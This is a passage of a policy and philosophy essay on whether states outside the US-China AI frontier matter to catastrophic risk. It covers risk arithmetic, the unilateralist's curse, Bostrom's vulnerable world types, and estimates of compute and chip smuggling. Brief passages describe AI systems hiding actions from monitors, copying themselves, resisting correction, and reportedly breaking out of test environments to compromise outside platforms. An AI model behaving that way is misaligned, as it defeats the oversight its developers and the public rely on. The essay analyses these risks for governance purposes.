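# Do states far from the AI frontier matter to catastrophic risk?

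## The argument, the reply and the terms they use

Governments and researchers who think artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe disagree about which countries such a catastrophe could come from. One view holds that only the United States and China matter, because other countries, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea, lack the chips, researchers and money to build the most capable systems. The opposing view holds that the danger of misuse and accident grows with the number of actors who have a dangerous capability, regardless of who had it first. Treaties, inspections and export controls all take scarce diplomatic effort, and a government that accepts the first view will direct nearly all of that effort at Washington and Beijing.

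In this debate, catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, or of a lasting loss of human control over events. The frontier is the set of most capable AI systems at a given time. A frontier state is one whose developers build systems at or near the frontier. Today these states are the United States and, some months behind, China. Every other country is a non-frontier state, whatever its wealth or intentions.

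### How developers build a frontier model

The systems at issue are general-purphose ones, in which a single model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and operate a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make them using deep learning. A developer sets up a network of simple processing units in layers, connected by links whose strengths are called weights. During training, the network works through billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. The weights store what the model has learned. Developers don't write the rules by hand, and they cannot fully predict or control how the finished model will behave.

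Developers build a model in stages. They first collect and clean a vast amount of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. Pre-training, the first round of training on that material, takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It uses a great deal of compute, meaning computing power, which developers count in operations or in chips. Post-training then refines the model by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. It needs less compute but much skilled labour. Finally, the developer adds other software, such as filters, web access and tools that let the model carry out tasks as an agent. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the report's estimate.

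Compute still matters after training, because running a model also takes chips. Recent "reasoning" models need more of them, since they generate long chains of intermediate steps before answering. A state that acquired a finished frontier model would therefore still need hardware to run it at scale.

### Closed and open weights

Most of the cost of developing a model goes into finding the right weights. The finished weights are a file, and copying it costs almost nothing by comparison. Who else gains the model's abilities therefore depends heavily on who can get that file.

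The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls. Customers send requests and receive answers, so the company can watch for abuse, refuse a request, fix a flaw for everyone at once or cut a user off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and modify them. Openness varies by degree, since some companies let customers adjust a closed model without giving them the weights, and most open-weight developers publish neither their training code nor their data.

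Open release lets poorer institutions study and adapt models they could never have trained, for instance for languages that commercial developers neglect, and it lets users keep sensitive data on their own systems. But it also ends the developer's control over the model. Users can remove safeguards by retraining the model on harmful examples, nobody monitors what they do with it afterwards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would be in much the same position, but with a more capable model and no legal or commercial reason to behave well.

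### Misuse, accident and loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The dispute over non-frontier states centers on the first two. Systemic risks, such as job losses or weaker critical thinking among people who rely on AI, come from wide adoption and play little part in the dispute.

Misuse is the intentional use of AI by a person or state to cause harm. The main candidates for catastrophic misuse are cyberattacks on vital infrastructure and attacks with biological or chemical weapons. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It remains hard to say how much the difficulty of obtaining materials still limits people who try to make them.

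An accident is harm from an AI system that nobody intended. Most accidents are small, such as a fabricated legal citation or an insecure piece of code, but the stakes rise when agents act in finance, energy or the military without a human checking each step. Loss of control is the extreme case, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* places it among the malfunctions. In such a scenario AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The experts name three conditions:

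- The systems have the capabilities to undermine control, such as hiding their actions from monitors, carrying out long plans and copying themselves to new machines.
- They have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully.
- Someone deploys them where they have, or can gain, the access and opportunity to do damage.

The second condition is the least intuitive because it requires no malice. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. A far more capable system with such a mismatch might resist correction while pursuing the wrong goal. A person could also deliberately set a system to escape oversight. That counts as misuse because it is intentional, but the outcome could be just as hard to reverse.

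Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them. According to the February report, the systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, but its evidence stops before December 2025. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, points to models that have since broken out of closed test environments and compromised outside platforms, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. These intrusions fall well short of an irreversible loss of control, but they involve some of the abilities on the experts' list.

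### The states in question

Non-frontier states have little in common except that they trail the leaders. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers that hope to gain an advantage in some part of the AI supply chain, whether chips, energy, data centres or talent. Many of them are mid-tier states, which can spend millions to a few billion dollars on AI but cannot match the leaders. Countries below this tier can at most download or rent AI systems that others have made.

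Arguments about misuse usually concern a smaller group of states. Writers on security often call Russia, Iran and North Korea revisionist, meaning that they seek to overturn the existing international order. The label is disputed because it assumes that this order is a neutral baseline, which the three governments do not accept, and because it groups together countries that differ greatly in size, weapons and aims. American officials have also applied it to China, so it does not separate frontier from non-frontier states. A country with a friendly foreign policy can still have accidents, so states that nobody calls revisionist could also cause a catastrophe.

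### The argument in four premises

The case for ignoring, or nearly ignoring, the non-frontier states can be set out as follows:

1. Two states, the United States and China, hold most of the inputs to frontier AI.
2. Dangerous capabilities reach other states too late to be catastrophic, or meet defences that are by then too strong.
3. Deterrence and the wish to survive restrain the states that do obtain such capabilities.
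4. Loss of control can begin only at the frontier.

Conclusion: governance effort belongs with the two leaders.

Premise 1 is about who can build the most capable systems. It does not address what happens when others reach a capability that the leaders had some time ago. Premises 2 and 3 are meant to rule out misuse. Premise 3 is needed only where premise 2 fails, and there it must rule out misuse alone. Premise 4 deals with loss of control. Only premise 2 covers lesser accidents, since the threat of retaliation does not prevent unintended harm.

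*The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023), published in Foreign Affairs that October, is an early statement of the two-power view. Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, wrote that there were "just two AI superpowers", because only the United States and China had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. They argued that this gave the two countries a narrow window to agree on guidelines against the most dangerous uses, and urged Presidents Biden and Xi to hold direct talks, perhaps around a meeting in San Francisco that November.

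That is premise 1 and something close to the conclusion, but premises 2 to 4 are missing, and parts of the article suggest the opposite conclusion. Kissinger and Allison ask whether AI will enable individuals or small groups to make viruses that kill on a scale once possible only for great powers. They describe how Washington and Moscow, rivals in almost everything, worked together against the spread of nuclear weapons because each feared third parties would get them. In the longer run they want a global AI order, with an international agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* accordingly reads the article as a call for the two powers to stop dangerous models from proliferating.

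There are two arguments for starting with Washington and Beijing. The first is that other states cannot do catastrophic harm, and effort spent on them is mostly wasted. The second is that other states might well do such harm, and the two leading states matter because they are best placed to keep the means out of other hands. The four premises describe the first argument. Anyone who makes the second has already conceded that premise 2 may be false.

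The idea behind premise 3 comes from the article's account of nuclear strategy. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening harm far greater than anything the attacker could gain. The defender has to be able to carry out the threat, and the adversary has to believe that it would. Premise 3 extends this reasoning from nuclear weapons to any weapons AI might help a government make or use.

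The two-power picture is still common three years later. *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026 by the American AI developer Anthropic, describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded and highly talented laboratories trying to build frontier AI. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim, since it competes with the Chinese laboratories and the paper argues for tighter limits on their access to chips. Segal, who has no such interest, also calls the AI world bipolar, with about 90 percent of the world's AI computing performance in the two countries as of May 2025.

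Policy commentators often go from there to the conclusion. According to a Carnegie Endowment essay (2026), the most consequential safety decisions will be made inside the two countries, each acting in its own national interest. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) makes the point in its title, and The Standard looks to "the two undisputed frontier powers" for leadership on global guardrails. The recommendations in these pieces don't depend on premises 2 to 4. The full argument reconstructs what someone would have to believe to go further and treat the remaining states as marginal.

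### The reply

Proponents of the reply can accept premise 1 as a description of the present and still reject the conclusion. They point to fixed capabilities, meaning set levels of ability that stay dangerous however far the frontier advances, such as the ability to help a novice make a known pathogen. A leader gets such a capability first, but many others can get it later, because training grows more efficient and followers can copy, buy or steal what they cannot build. Premise 1 therefore does not settle how many will eventually have it. Against premise 2, proponents argue that this spread, or diffusion, may outpace defence. The lag between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its arrival elsewhere could be shorter than the time needed to develop vaccines or repair software, and each new holder adds a further chance of misuse or accident, even if no single one is likely to cause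 a disaster. Against premise 3, they argue that deterrence works only on a government that expects its enemies to trace the attack, has something left to lose and controls its own forces. A regime close to collapse may not meet these conditions, and threats cannot deter accidents. Against premise 4, they argue that a copied model keeps its capabilities and flaws, while whoever runs the copy decides what it can reach. A state that removed the safeguards and connected such a model to a power grid or military network might start a loss of control without having trained a model itself.

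Much of this reply depends on quantities it does not give. One is the length of the adaptation buffer, the time between when a dangerous capability is first seen and when it becomes widely available, during which governments and companies can build defences. Another is uplift, or how much AI adds to what an actor could already do without it. A state with weapons laboratories may make better use of a model's advice than a lone novice could, but it may also need that advice less.

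Some support for the reply comes from people who accept premise 1. Anthropic warns in the same paper that Chinese laboratories often release capable models with open weights, so any state or non-state actor can use them, including for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Caixin Global's *As AI Risks Rise, China and US Search for Different Guardrails* (2026), Washington and Beijing both worry about the spread of models and their misuse by non-state actors. Nonzero's *AI enlightenment is dawning*, a newsletter commentary, agrees with a Foreign Affairs essay that regulating AI in some countries achieves little if others leave it unregulated.

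According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, early proposals to restrict access to compute were aimed at the misuse of advanced AI in general, and American attention shifted to China in particular around 2021 and 2022. The author considers that shift a mistake but allows that the original worry about terrorists and other non-state actors may have been sound. The author has no doubt that American and Chinese companies lead the field by a wide margin.

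A separate objection does not dispute the four premises but denies that the conclusion follows. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that the two superpowers have put their technological ambitions ahead of cooperation on safety, so building international safety frameworks now falls to middle powers in Europe, Asia and elsewhere. On this view, a country with almost no power to cause the risk can still matter a good deal to governing it.

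## What it means to call a state marginal to a risk

People who say that a state hardly matters to catastrophic risk can mean at least four different things:

- Share: little of the total chance of a catastrophe comes from that state.
- Difference: the total would barely fall if the state, or its AI systems, disappeared.
- Scale: the worst harm the state could do is of limited size.
- Leverage: the state can do little to lower the risk, whoever the risk comes from.

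For any two of these senses, a state can be marginal in one and not in the other. For example, its share of a risk can be small even though it makes a large difference to that risk. Suppose a weapon needs ten parts, and ten states each make one part that nobody else can make. If the risk is divided evenly, each state's share is a tenth, yet the weapon can't be built if any one of them drops out. The philosopher Derek Parfit used cases like this against what he called the share-of-the-total view. On that view, as Carter explains in *Dilemmas*, two friends who together save a hundred lives get credit for fifty each. In Parfit's Second Rescue Mission, retold in *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, four rescuers can save a hundred people only if all four take part. Each rescuer's share is twenty-five lives, but all hundred people would die if any one rescuer were absent, so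 the differences the rescuers make add up to more than the total number of lives saved.

A country could be the source of a catastrophe even if its share of the risk is small or removing it would make no difference. For example, a stable country might keep a pathogen able to kill hundreds of millions in one well-guarded laboratory, with a one-in-a-million chance of escape each year. The potential harm is vast, but the country's share of the risk is tiny. Or two countries might run identical AI systems with a flaw that the same event would trigger in both. Either failure alone would be a catastrophe, but removing one country would make no difference because the other's system would still fail.

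A state can also have leverage over a risk without contributing to it. A country with no dangerous programme may host one of the few companies that make DNA to order, and could require it to refuse suspicious customers from anywhere. A small state that could harm nobody may hold up a treaty that takes effect only when every signatory has ratified it. Conversely, the world might be much safer without a collapsing state whose armed factions have seized dangerous systems, but its government cannot stop them.

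The four premises of the two-power argument concern share, difference and scale. Its conclusion, that governance effort should focus on the two leaders, also depends on leverage, which none of the premises covers.

### Two leaders and twenty followers

Share and difference also depend on whether one counts states individually or as a group. Suppose two leading states each have a 1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, twenty followers each have a 0.1 percent chance, and all the chances are independent. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

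Each of the two leaders has a 0.99 probability of getting through the year without causing a catastrophe, so the chance that at least one of them causes one is 1 − 0.99^2, or 1.99 percent. For the twenty followers, the chance is 1 − 0.999^20, or 1.98 percent. For all twenty-two states together, it is 3.93 percent, slightly less than the sum of the two figures because both groups could fail in the same year.

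Removing one follower lowers that total by about 0.1 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for one leader. Each follower is therefore marginal when considered alone, but removing all twenty lowers the total by 1.94 points, about as much as removing both leaders. If these rates held for ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 33 percent with the followers and 18 percent without them.

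This result depends on the numbers chosen. If each follower's chance were 0.01 percent, all twenty together would contribute only 0.2 percent. Judging whether the group matters therefore requires knowing both the number of states and the chance for each, and nobody has measured the chance.

The group total is also little help in deciding what to do about any one state. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, criticised Parfit for supposing that there is an easy, practical way to get from the total effects of a set of acts to responsibility for single ones. She was writing about moral responsibility, but a foreign ministry with a limited budget has a similar difficulty. It should compare how much each measure can reduce the risk. Pressure on a single follower can reduce it by a tenth of a point at most, while a measure that reaches all twenty, such as keeping a dangerous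 model from being published, might reduce it by nearly two points.

### When the followers' risks are linked

Independence is a doubtful assumption when followers get their AI from the same place. If each follower's chance stays at 0.1 percent, links between them can lower the group's figure a great deal but can hardly raise it, because twenty chances of 0.1 percent can never combine to more than 2 percent.

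Suppose all twenty followers run the same downloaded model, and its flaw appears everywhere at once or not at all. The chance that at least one follower causes a catastrophe is then 0.1 percent a year, the same as for a single state. Removing one follower doesn't lower that chance, because the other nineteen would still fail. The average number of failures is the same as for independent followers, but those would produce one failure about every fifty years, while linked followers would produce twenty at once about every thousand years. The linked case is much safer if one failure is enough to ruin the world, but it may be worse if the world could cope with one failure but not twenty.

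Twenty followers using the same model amount to a single risk only if the same event would set off its flaws for all of them. Suppose the model has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious flaw and, if it does, each follower has a 1 percent chance of setting it off through its own use. Each follower's overall chance is still 0.1 percent, and the chance that at least one of them sets it off is 1.82 percent, close to the figure for independent risks.

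A shared defence can also shrink the group's risk. If a vaccine or a software patch has a 90 percent chance of stopping every follower but does nothing to stop the leaders, the followers' total risk falls to 0.2 percent, and they become marginal even as a group.

Sharing can raise the risk if it increases each follower's individual chance. A downloaded model may be far more capable than anything the followers would have built, and one user may publish a way to remove its safeguards that the others then adopt. If each follower's chance rose from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, with separate triggers, the group's combined chance would be 9.5 percent, well above the leaders'.

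| Assumption about the followers | Followers together | All 22 states | Fall if one follower goes | Fall if all followers go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 0.1% each | 1.98% | 3.93% | 0.10 points | 1.94 points |
| Same model, all fail together | 0.10% | 2.09% | none | 0.10 points |
| Same model, possible flaw, separate triggers | 1.82% | 3.77% | 0.08 points | 1.78 points |
| One defence, 90% likely to stop them all | 0.20% | 2.18% | 0.01 points | 0.19 points |
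| Same model raises each chance to 0.5% | 9.54% | 11.34% | 0.45 points | 9.35 points |

Leaders and followers can also be linked. If the followers are dangerous only because one leader published its model, removing that leader removes their risk as well as its own, and in the independent case the total risk drops from 3.93 to 1 percent. The difference the leader makes then overlaps with the difference the followers make, as the rescuers' did. Someone who blames only the publisher, or only the users, leaves out a necessary condition for the harm.

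Philosophers have disagreed about how to judge an agent whose removal would change nothing because others would cause the harm anyway. According to Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, Parfit relied mainly on intuitions about such cases when he argued that the effects of a single act are not all that counts. Parfit later changed his mind, writing in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), that the mistake had been his and that "we never need to appeal to these effects", meaning the effects of what people do together. This disagreement matters little for assessing risk, because nobody disputes that removing all of twenty states that fail together would change the outcome even though removing any one of them would not.

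### The unilateralist's curse

The example treats each state's chance of causing a catastrophe as given. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows how such a chance can arise even when everyone means well.

In their model, N agents can each start some project alone, and each wants to do so only if it would benefit everyone. The project's true value, V, is negative. Each agent estimates V with a random error, independent of the others' errors and as likely to be too high as too low, and goes ahead if the estimate comes out positive. If p is the chance that a given agent wrongly goes ahead, the chance that at least one of them does is

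P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The same formula produced the 1.98 percent for the followers, but p is now the probability of an error of judgement. If V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16 percent. P is then 29 percent for two agents, about 50 percent for four and 97 percent for twenty. P rises because the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome, and that estimate tends to be further from the truth when there are more agents.

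One of their historical cases is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Because one person was enough to introduce them, everyone else's restraint did not prevent the damage.

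For AI, this means well-intentioned governments should be counted too. A ministry might publish a dangerous model because it believes the benefit to its hospitals outweighs the risk. The curse also makes the difference each agent makes misleading, because removing one agent matters least when so many can act that someone almost certainly will. With twenty agents, removing one lowers P only from 97 to 96 percent, and lowering it to about half would require removing sixteen.

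Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which agents in this position hold back more than their own judgement suggests, for instance by accepting a majority vote or deferring to existing institutions. They admit that deferring to national law may only move the problem to the level of nations, since the nation that rates the project most highly is then the most likely to permit it. They add that the curse also works in reverse. Where every agent can block a project, a good one becomes less likely to go ahead as the number of agents grows, so bringing more states into a treaty that needs unanimity makes good proposals less likely to pass.

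Their own paper raises the important objection that much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved, and it is not clear that a rule of conformity would have improved history. They reply that successes may simply be better remembered than failures, and that the curse could be real even if it has so far offset an excess of deference. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, goes further and argues that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far exceed the costs. But it makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where it says the potential harms are widely understood and well-meaning individuals play at most a minor part. That exception covers much of the concern about dangerous AI, though governments may not understand the harms of a new model before they release it.

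A commenter on the essay adds that the model assumes agents who share an idea of the common good, which governments often don't. This matters for the proposed remedy, because a state that wants to hurt its rivals has no reason to defer to their vote, but it matters less for the arithmetic. If some of the twenty have hostile aims, they may act out of hostility as well as error, and P still rises with every state added unless the new state's chance of acting is zero or its action depends entirely on another's.

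Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but questions how often it applies. He observes that any city could probably afford to spray sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, but that it seems very unlikely to do so over the objections of the rest of the world. Governments negotiate over such things until the powerful ones grudgingly agree and the weaker objectors are few enough to overrule. If the same holds for AI, the weaker states' decisions are far from independent, and the two leaders could restrain most of them. But Armstrong thinks the curse applies most strongly to rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and in 2016 he put future AI in all three classes. States are also easier to restrain when others can watch them. Everyone could see a sulphate programme, but a state could run a downloaded model on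 its own servers without other governments knowing.

### Easy destruction and powerful rivals

How much the number of actors matters depends on what a technology lets them do and what they gain by doing it. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also co-wrote the paper on the curse, classifies the dangers that technologies could pose. Its hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The present order has weak preventive policing, weak global governance and a wide range of human motives, including those of a few people who would destroy civilisation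 even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

A Type-1 vulnerability arises when mass destruction becomes too easy. Bostrom's example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never do it, but among billions some would, and they would destroy one city after another. The more destructive a single attack is, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could release a pathogen that killed billions, civilisation would probably collapse within a few years.

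In a Type-2a vulnerability, those able to cause the destruction have an incentive to do so, and they may be only two superpowers or a handful of states. Bostrom's example is a world in which either of two nuclear powers could destroy the other's arsenal by striking first. Each would have reason to attack first, even if neither wanted war. Bostrom also includes races in which rivals keep developing a technology despite a known chance of disaster, because each fears that the other will get there first.

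Whether a state is marginal to a risk depends on which of the two types the risk belongs to. Under Type-2a, a more peaceful outlook in even a few powerful capitals could greatly improve the odds, and a state without the technology contributes little to the danger. Under Type-1, Bostrom writes that for a sufficiently deadly biological technology it would be unacceptable for "even a single state" to fail to control its population. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. The failing state need not be hostile or have a weapons programme. It may refuse to impose such control on privacy grounds, or be unable to police its own territory. Removing some of the dangerous actors may also achieve little. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because halving helps only if it brings the number below the threshold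 for devastation, and nobody knows whether that threshold is one person or thousands.

The economist Robin Hanson questions whether the world is moving towards Type-1 at all. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, hacking or other means. He also warns that policy designed around extreme cases tends to be bad. His request for data is fair, and evidence that AI is getting cheaper would not meet it, because AI is only one input to the damage small groups can do. But data on past attacks would be a poor guide to a capability that has only just appeared.

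In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković accepts much of Bostrom's framework but disputes two parts of it. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing which are deadly. Ćirković replies that researchers could map which technologies lead to which, to find the dangerous ones in advance. This is a little unfair, since Bostrom himself amends the image and recommends slowing dangerous research relative to protective research. Ćirković also denies that the number of people with apocalyptic motives is fixed, arguing that totalitarian regimes and ideologies help produce them, though his main example is a character in a novel. If he is right, the intrusive surveillance that Bostrom describes as a defence against Type-1 vulnerabilities could add to the danger.

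Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, contrasts that hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which says it is extremely unlikely that any technology will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under today's weak governance. He sees a continuum between the two and thinks many disputes about AI risk come down to where people place themselves on it. He adds that how easy destruction is depends partly on circumstances. For example, whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends on how well existing immune systems can respond. A capability that is a Type-1 danger in one decade may therefore be manageable in the next.

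The dispute over non-frontier states is largely about which of Bostrom's types AI resembles. He names AI as a possible source of Type-2a dangers, and the two-power argument fits that type because it describes two rivals who alone have the means and who push each other forward. The reply fits Type-1, with capabilities that get cheaper and easier to use until many actors have them. The same capability could fit both types at different times. Bostrom notes that a dangerous technology may at first need special equipment and training, and may take some years to come within reach of an average person. He adds that a leader's caution achieves little if many careless followers then get the same technology.

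Mid-tier states don't fit either type well. They have far more money and skill than a group of five, so they could acquire a capability long before it was easy enough to count as Type-1. Unlike most of the people in Bostrom's Type-1 scenario, they also have territory, cities and a government to lose.

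## How concentrated compute, talent and capital are

Premise 1 is that the United States and China hold most of the inputs to frontier AI, and they do have most of the world's AI chips, elite researchers and investment. But the split between them varies considerably by input, and the United States is so far ahead in compute that the phrase "two AI superpowers" is misleading.

### Where the chips are

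Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has used customs records and production data to estimate which countries AI chips went to. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that, as of October 2026, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries together received about 18 percent.

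The American share of new compute has been rising. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data, puts it at 60 to 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 percent of the chips by number, but those chips were weaker.

An older estimate gives China a larger share. As of May 2025, Epoch AI put about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the main type of AI chip, and a cluster is many of them wired together to work on one task. Together, these figures match the 90 percent that Segal gives for the two countries. But *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind them, presents them as shares of its own dataset, which covers only some of the world's clusters.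 The Federal Reserve (2026), which also uses Epoch's cluster data, cautions that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and are lower bounds.

The two estimates differ partly because one covers all AI chips delivered over more than four years, while the other covers known clusters at one moment. The cluster sample probably misses many smaller installations, which may be why it leaves only 10 percent for the rest of the world. The dates also matter, because the United States received an unusually large share of the chips delivered after May 2025.

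A third estimate, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, counts each chip under the company that owns it, wherever the chip is and whoever rents it. The American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Some of their data centres are abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in the estimate because they rent nearly all their compute. A data centre in Malaysia might have an American owner and a Chinese tenant. The tenant matters most for judging risk, but all three estimates sort chips by location or owner.

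### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and a black market has emerged in response. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an American AI chip, measured in operations per second. The median estimate would be about a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's.

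Epoch estimated the amount of diverted compute in two ways. It first added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases gave a median of about 530,000. It then estimated the trade inside China from the number of sellers and the volumes they handle, which gave about 700,000. The two results are close, but both depend on guesses. Epoch's central guess is that 25 percent of diverted compute is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. It based that rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

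There is now little doubt that chips are smuggled to China on a large scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. In December 2026 he told a congressional committee under oath that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it, according to *Jensen Huang says Nvidia chips were diverted to China, reversing denials* in The Business Times.

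Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which was generally legal until late 2026. Epoch's smuggling figure excludes these chips. Chinese companies lease about 65 percent of data centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) that China's legal, smuggled, domestically made and rented chips total about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though it is confident of that number only to within an order of magnitude.

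These estimates are reasonably consistent. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3 percent of the world's stock, the stock at the end of 2025 was about 22 million. Epoch's ratios imply that China had about 1.2 million from legal purchases and its own factories, or between 5 and 6 percent. Smuggled chips bring the total to about 1.9 million, or 8 to 9 percent, and rented chips bring it close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million, or 13 percent. At the top of Epoch's range for smuggling, China's share would be about 17 percent. So smuggling matters a great deal to China's laboratories but still leaves the country far behind the United States.

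American policy could change these shares within a year or two. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a rule on rented compute that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to ship chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's compute and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. It doubts whether the department will enforce the rule. Meanwhile, American chipmakers have received approval to sell Chinese buyers about 880,000 less advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so delivering all the chips would add nearly half as much computing power as China had inside its borders at the end of 2025.

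### Huawei and the Horinger data centre

China's own chips come mainly from Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory to supply them with data fast enough, and Chinese factories make little of it. Epoch projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, a combined gap of about a hundredfold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply that year, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

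Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI estimated the site's power use from the cooling equipment in satellite images, then inferred the number of chips from that and from Huawei's sales. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports the result as some 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, Huawei's main model, and 8,000 older ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) equates these to about 81,000 H100s, at a cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch expects the site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, by which time Colossus 2 will have grown too. China has plenty of electricity, so power is not what limits the site.

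### Researchers and money

Talent is the one input in which China leads. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, a research centre, tracked 10,280 researchers whose papers were accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About three-quarters of them now work in China or the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. China has roughly 4,100 and the United States 3,500, which puts China six percentage points ahead. In 2022 the United States was well ahead.

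The American position depends on immigration. Only 34 percent of the researchers working in the United States took their first degree there, compared with 97 percent of those working in China. Training researchers achieves little for a country if they leave. Only a tenth of the 411 researchers in the 2025 group who took their first degree in India still work there. Ma and Yang could track only authors who kept up detailed online profiles, and conference papers are a poor guide to who knows how to run a frontier training project, because the leading companies keep much of that knowledge to themselves. Still, a quarter of these elite researchers work outside the United States and China, a larger share than the rest of the world has of compute.

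Capital is more one-sided. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a compilation on a trading website, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures overstate the American lead because they exclude Chinese state funding for AI. Spending by the big technology companies is a better guide to who is building data centres. For 2026, Heffernan reports projections of about $764 billion for five American companies and $102 billion for four Chinese ones, a ratio of about seven to one, which is similar to the ratio for compute. Epoch finds a similar gap in revenue, with China's six leading AI firms earning about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

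For a mid-tier state, raising these sums matters less than getting the chips. Several governments could afford a second Horinger, but Nvidia can't legally sell to all of them, and Huawei has too few chips to supply them all.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea as builders

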